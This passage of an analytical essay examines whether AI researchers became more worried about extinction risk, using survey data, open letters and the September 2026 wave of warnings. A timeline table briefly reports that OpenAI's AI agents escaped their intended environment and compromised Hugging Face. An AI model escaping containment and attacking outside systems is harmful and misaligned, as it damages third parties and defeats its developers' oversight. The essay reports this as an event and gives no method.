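| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for human-level AI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, as would be expected after a sudden advance in AI capabilities. This supports the researchers who became worried and say that the new chatbots made human-level AI seem closer, since forecasts from a large anonymous sample moved in the same direction at about the same time.

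The typical researcher did not become more worried about extinction. The median estimate stayed at 5%, the mean fell, and fewer people gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more. If most researchers had gone from dismissing the danger to taking it seriously, at least one of these figures should have risen.

The wording of the question explains how forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive could move while the 5% did not. Respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and then say how it would turn out, so someone who now expects it in 2047 instead of 2060 has no obvious reason to change that answer. Suppose that in 2022 a researcher gave human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2047, and a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly if it did. The chance of both was 2%. If the first figure rose to 50% a year later, the chance of both would be 2.5%,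 and few people would announce a change of mind over half a percentage point. Hinton's and Bengio's forecasts moved much further, from several decades to between 5 and 20 years.

One might still expect a shorter timeline to raise the conditional figure a little, since it leaves less time to make AI safe. Perhaps respondents didn't think about it that way, or the chatbots may have reassured them on one point, because a system that understands what people mean seems less likely to misread its instructions than Russell's coffee robot. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

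The fall in the mean may not be real. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question about good and bad outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If people with little interest in the subject were more likely to skip the question in 2022, those who did answer would have been unusually worried.

The share of respondents who wanted safety research to have more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, while forecasts hardly moved. It rose by only two points after ChatGPT, which could be chance. Respondents in the later surveys also rated Russell's problem, that advanced AI gives us exactly what we ask for and not what we want, as more important and harder to solve than respondents in 2016 did. This slow rise fits the influence of arguments and the topic's growing respectability better than a single shock. Researchers who now credit ChatGPT for their worry may have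 been part of this earlier shift, but it was gradual and left them no obvious date to remember.

### Converts a median can hide

The median estimate of AI risk can stay steady while many individual researchers become more worried. If 5% of researchers raised their estimate from 1% to 21%, the mean would rise by one percentage point and the median might not move. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 5% of them is 1,000 people, enough to supply many news stories about researchers changing their minds. Other researchers may also have become less worried over the same months, offsetting part of the change.

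Only surveys that return to the same people can count how many of them changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts' average forecast rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much, so about a quarter of the panel revised their view substantially in nine months, and these changes mostly cancelled out.

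The scale measures how much people think AI will matter, not whether they think it will be dangerous, so the panel can't show how many became worried about catastrophe. Asking the same people about extinction more than once would give the best survey evidence on people becoming worried.

### Objections to the surveys

The AI Impacts figures depend heavily on wording. Half the respondents gave the probability of human-level AI by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years and the second group's within 17. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Such large effects from small changes in wording make 2047 unreliable as a literal forecast.

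The effects of question wording matter less for the 13-year change, because the researchers used both kinds of question in 2022 and 2023. Even the group whose wording pushed forecasts later expected human-level AI sooner in 2023 than the combined sample had in 2022.

The 5% median may also be unreliable because people seldom use very small probabilities in ordinary life. A researcher who types "5%" may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown how much this reduces the effect. If many respondents use 5% to mean "small", the median could stay there even if their beliefs change considerably.

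Grace and colleagues also tried three other versions of the extinction question, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. This is some evidence that the exact wording didn't matter much, but it doesn't answer the objection above, because every version asked for a percentage.

Researchers may also have copied the figure. The 2022 result received wide publicity, and the 2023 invitation linked to earlier surveys. Someone with no firm opinion could have remembered that colleagues said 5% and given the same answer, so colleagues could have had a small influence even though the survey was anonymous.

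Only 17% of the people contacted responded to the survey in 2022, and 15% in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the questions favoured an alarmist view. It also reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading them. If sceptics are less likely to respond, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is.

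AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which replies to critics, gives the strongest evidence against a large bias of this kind. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and respondents were paid, so people with no interest in AI risk had a reason to answer. Those who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

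AI Impacts accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that this might apply to 10% of those who didn't respond. Even that would not change the median. About 17,200 of the 20,000 people contacted in 2023 did not respond, so 10% is 1,720 people. If all of them would have given less than 5%, and everyone else resembles the respondents, 58% of whom gave 5% or more, then about 10,600 of the 20,000, or 53%, would still be at 5% or above. If the share were 20% instead, the median would fall below 5%.

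### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject AI Impacts' approach, arguing that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The University College London team invited 99,516 authors of AI-related papers to a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

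Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. More named malicious use (about 11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

This result is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, which asked a different question. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had similar priorities, and 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Both results suggest that many researchers see catastrophe as a real possibility but not as their main worry. Most of them lack AI risk concern as defined here, which includes the belief that the danger deserves action now.

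The London team got usable responses from about 4% of the people they invited, a lower rate than AI Impacts. They offered no payment, and their sample included people who only apply AI in other fields. They surveyed researchers once, so they can't show a change, but they did so more than a year after the warnings of spring 2023. If those warnings had made extinction the main concern of AI researchers, more than 3% would have named it.

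Researchers' views on the pace of development may have shifted more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the 2024 London survey, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced models.

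The three figures rise in order, as we would expect if the events of 2026 had alarmed the profession, but each comes from a different question and a different sample. Someone who opposes going "as fast as possible" may be happy with the current speed, and someone who wants a slowdown may be thinking about jobs or cyberattacks. The safest comparison would repeat the 2023 question word for word, with authors from the same six venues.

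### The letters of spring 2023

In late March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the letter that Bengio signed asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio both signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

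A list of signatures mixes new converts with people who had held the belief for years. Russell, who signed both documents, had been making the argument for most of a decade. The signing dates don't separate the two groups, because everyone signs after the document appears.

No major new model came out shortly before the May statement, but Hinton had resigned four weeks earlier and Bengio had published his article on rogue AI eight days earlier. The timing looks more like an effect of social cues than of a sudden advance in capabilities, though researchers may have needed two months to absorb what GPT-4 could do, and organisers need time to collect signatures. The Center for AI Safety presented the statement partly as a way to disclose beliefs. It wrote in the introduction that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create common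 knowledge of how many experts shared them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The October survey is the best check on whether the letters changed researchers' private beliefs. It began four months after the extinction statement, and the typical respondent was no more worried than before ChatGPT. The letters did not raise the median researcher's anonymous estimate of the danger, though they may have changed what researchers felt able to say, what governments discussed and what journalists asked.

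### The warnings of September 2026

PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) confirms that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. The posts that Zeteo reproduced have time stamps from a time zone where it was already 9 September. The table gives the time between each reply and the post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

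| Person | Time after Coxon's post | What they wrote | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | 1 hour 23 minutes | Risk that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10% | Lead author of a 2019 paper on AI systems that acquire unintended goals |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 4 hours 38 minutes | No figure for extinction, but humanity will need luck at the current pace | None given |
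| Anna Wang, Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | 16 hours 11 minutes | Coxon's view is common among Wang's peers | Describes colleagues' existing views |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | 21 hours 20 minutes | Would give up all equity for a 1% better chance of survival | None given |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | By 10 September | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | Co-wrote a 2021 paper on why AI agents tend to seek power, and left DeepMind in June |

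None of these five posts describes a recent change of mind. Hubinger and Turner had published on the danger years before and had worked on preventing it. Hubinger publicly put a number on the risk of human extinction less than an hour and a half after Coxon's post, so it is very unlikely that the post persuaded him. Wang's statement is also about a belief that colleagues already held. Wolfe and Thomas don't say when they began to worry, but a short post has little room for that history.

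Several others joined in. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, both safety researchers at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, and Chivers calls him a longstanding believer. The new part of his statement was how soon he thought people could lose control of AI.

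Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so speaking out was expensive. Giving up money for a belief shows that someone holds it strongly, but it doesn't show when or why they formed it. In the posts quoted in the press, Coxon explains why he resigned but doesn't describe an earlier time when he thought the danger was nonsense, so counting his resignation as a conversion would be a mistake.

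A statement from six weeks earlier is further evidence that the belief was older. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow it down. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. More than 1,200 people had signed by 30 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories by 19 September. At least 86% of them had therefore signed before Coxon posted anything, and some of the rest probably signed in August.

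### Private worry and public silence

Social scientists describe two ways that public statements can give a poor picture of private beliefs. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others don't, because they take each other's silence as disagreement. It can happen without anyone saying anything false. Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), means knowingly misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. The two often reinforce each other, since every person who hides a view makes the others feel more alone in holding it.

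Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. In his model, each person has a threshold, the amount of public opposition they need to see before they will join it. Take a team of ten AI researchers who all privately think that their work could end in catastrophe. The first will say so regardless. The others will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have done so:

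0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first researcher speaks, but everyone else needs at least two colleagues to have spoken, so the rest of the team stays silent. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 gets a job offer elsewhere, that person has less to lose, and their threshold drops to 1. They speak, which brings the total to two. That is enough for the next person to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken.

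Ten researchers might already be worried about AI when a job offer prompts one of them to say so publicly, and the other nine follow within days. An outsider who counts warnings will probably conclude that something persuaded the nine, though nobody's belief about AI has changed. The job offer has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, and if an interviewer asked the last few speakers why they spoke "now", they would talk about their colleagues' posts.

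Parts of this picture fit AI companies, where, according to Coxon, senior people tone down their private fears when talking to the press. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. On 28 July the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). In that copy, 267 of 1,134 people (24%) had signed anonymously, even though the heads of their own laboratories had also signed.

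The AI Impacts surveys also show that many researchers worried privately before it was common to say so. In summer 2022, months before ChatGPT, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Yet 59% of those who answered a question in the same survey about other people's concerns said those concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Researchers may have been thinking of the general public, whose reasons for worrying could be poor even if the danger is real. But people who take their own worry seriously and assume that others' worries are ignorant could easily fall into pluralistic ignorance.

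A simple relationship limits how much of a wave conversion can explain:

public warnings = researchers who privately worry × share of them who speak

Suppose staff at AI companies resembled the 2023 survey respondents, 38% of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Even if every other employee came to agree, the number holding that view would grow by a factor of only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. If public warnings grew tenfold, the share of worried people willing to speak must have grown by a factor of at least 3.8. The more employees were privately worried at the start, the more of any rise in warnings must come from a greater willingness to speak.

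A weakness of this reasoning is that someone can give a 10% estimate in a survey without being worried enough to warn the public. Some respondents who gave that estimate may have thought about the subject only briefly, and an employee who went from that to serious worry about AI would be a convert for outreach groups' purposes.

Preference falsification can work in both directions, so a wave of warnings could overstate how many people worry as easily as earlier silence understated it. Once most of a team has signed a statement, a sceptic may sign too or keep quiet about their doubts. Anonymous signatures would not reveal this, because people under pressure to agree would want colleagues to see their names.

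Disclosure can also change other researchers' minds. A researcher who learns that forty respected colleagues have been worried for years has evidence about the danger and may reasonably raise her own estimate that same week, even though her colleagues' views have not changed.

An anonymous survey could distinguish these processes with two questions, one on how likely people think a catastrophe is and one on how they think their typical colleague would answer. Under pluralistic ignorance, the guesses about colleagues would be lower than the colleagues' real answers. After a wave of warnings, disclosure alone would raise the guesses but not people's own estimates, whereas conversion would raise both.

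### Too many triggers at once

A researcher who became more worried in September 2026 could name any of several recent events as the reason. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes most of the events in the table.

| Date (2026) | Event | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Capability shock |
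| Late July | Over 1,100 company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Social cue |
| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large advance in science, coding and cybersecurity | Capability shock |
| 6 September | Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer | Argument and social cue |
| 8 September | OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | Capability shock |
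| 8 September | Coxon resigned | Argument and social cue |

Given the dates, neither GPT-6 Astra nor Coxon can have persuaded anyone to sign a statement in July. The agents' escape may have led some people to sign, but the organisers had probably started work before OpenAI disclosed it, since they had to agree on a text and approach staff at rival companies.

The dates can't rule out any of the six events as an influence on people who first spoke on 9 September, because all six had already happened. The mathematical proof and Coxon's resignation came on the same day. Hubinger's reply mentions Coxon, so Coxon's post probably prompted it, but a researcher's estimate of the danger could have risen over the previous week because of GPT-6 Astra and Pachocki's essay. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a 15 September analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin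 attributes the sudden alarm to both the incidents and the researchers' warnings.

People can misdate even well-documented events. The agents' escape became public in July, but Axios's September article put it in the previous month. If a news organisation can make that mistake so soon afterwards, a researcher recalling the sequence three years later could easily put the escape after the model release, or remember both as one event.

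Some of the events also caused others. Pachocki could see what OpenAI's models could do before the public could, and his essay was partly a response to that. A researcher at another company who read the essay and became worried was reacting to a social cue, an argument and, indirectly, a capability shock. The question of which of the three was "really" responsible has no good answer, because Pachocki probably wouldn't have written the essay without the new models.

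Researchers can also be shocked more than once. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, wrote under the July statement that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months for years, however often she revised her predictions. If someone like Chan became worried gradually, the release nearest to her first public statement would look like the trigger.

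Lichtenberg compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. Jan Leike's warning on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although all three made broadly similar complaints. This suggests that something other than its content set Coxon's warning apart. By September the public had turned against data centres, the July statement had appeared and GPT-6 Astra was five days old. Any of these could have helped Coxon's warning spread, but the comparison can't separate their effects because all three circumstances had changed since February.

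Lichtenberg suggests another explanation, the availability cascade, an idea from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. Chance can decide which post starts a cascade, for instance if a few popular accounts share it early. A cascade can spread a true warning as well as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against what he said.

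Walker and colleagues found a more reliable approach when a survey about Donald Trump happened to be under way as a jury convicted him. A similar survey of AI researchers, open from 1 to 20 September, would have allowed a comparison of answers from before and after each event. It could have measured the effect of GPT-6 Astra separately, since nothing else of that size happened for three days. Dates alone could not have separated the effect of the proof from that of Coxon's resignation. That would have required asking each respondent which of the two they had heard about, and finding enough mathematicians who don't read social media and enough social media users who don't follow mathematics.
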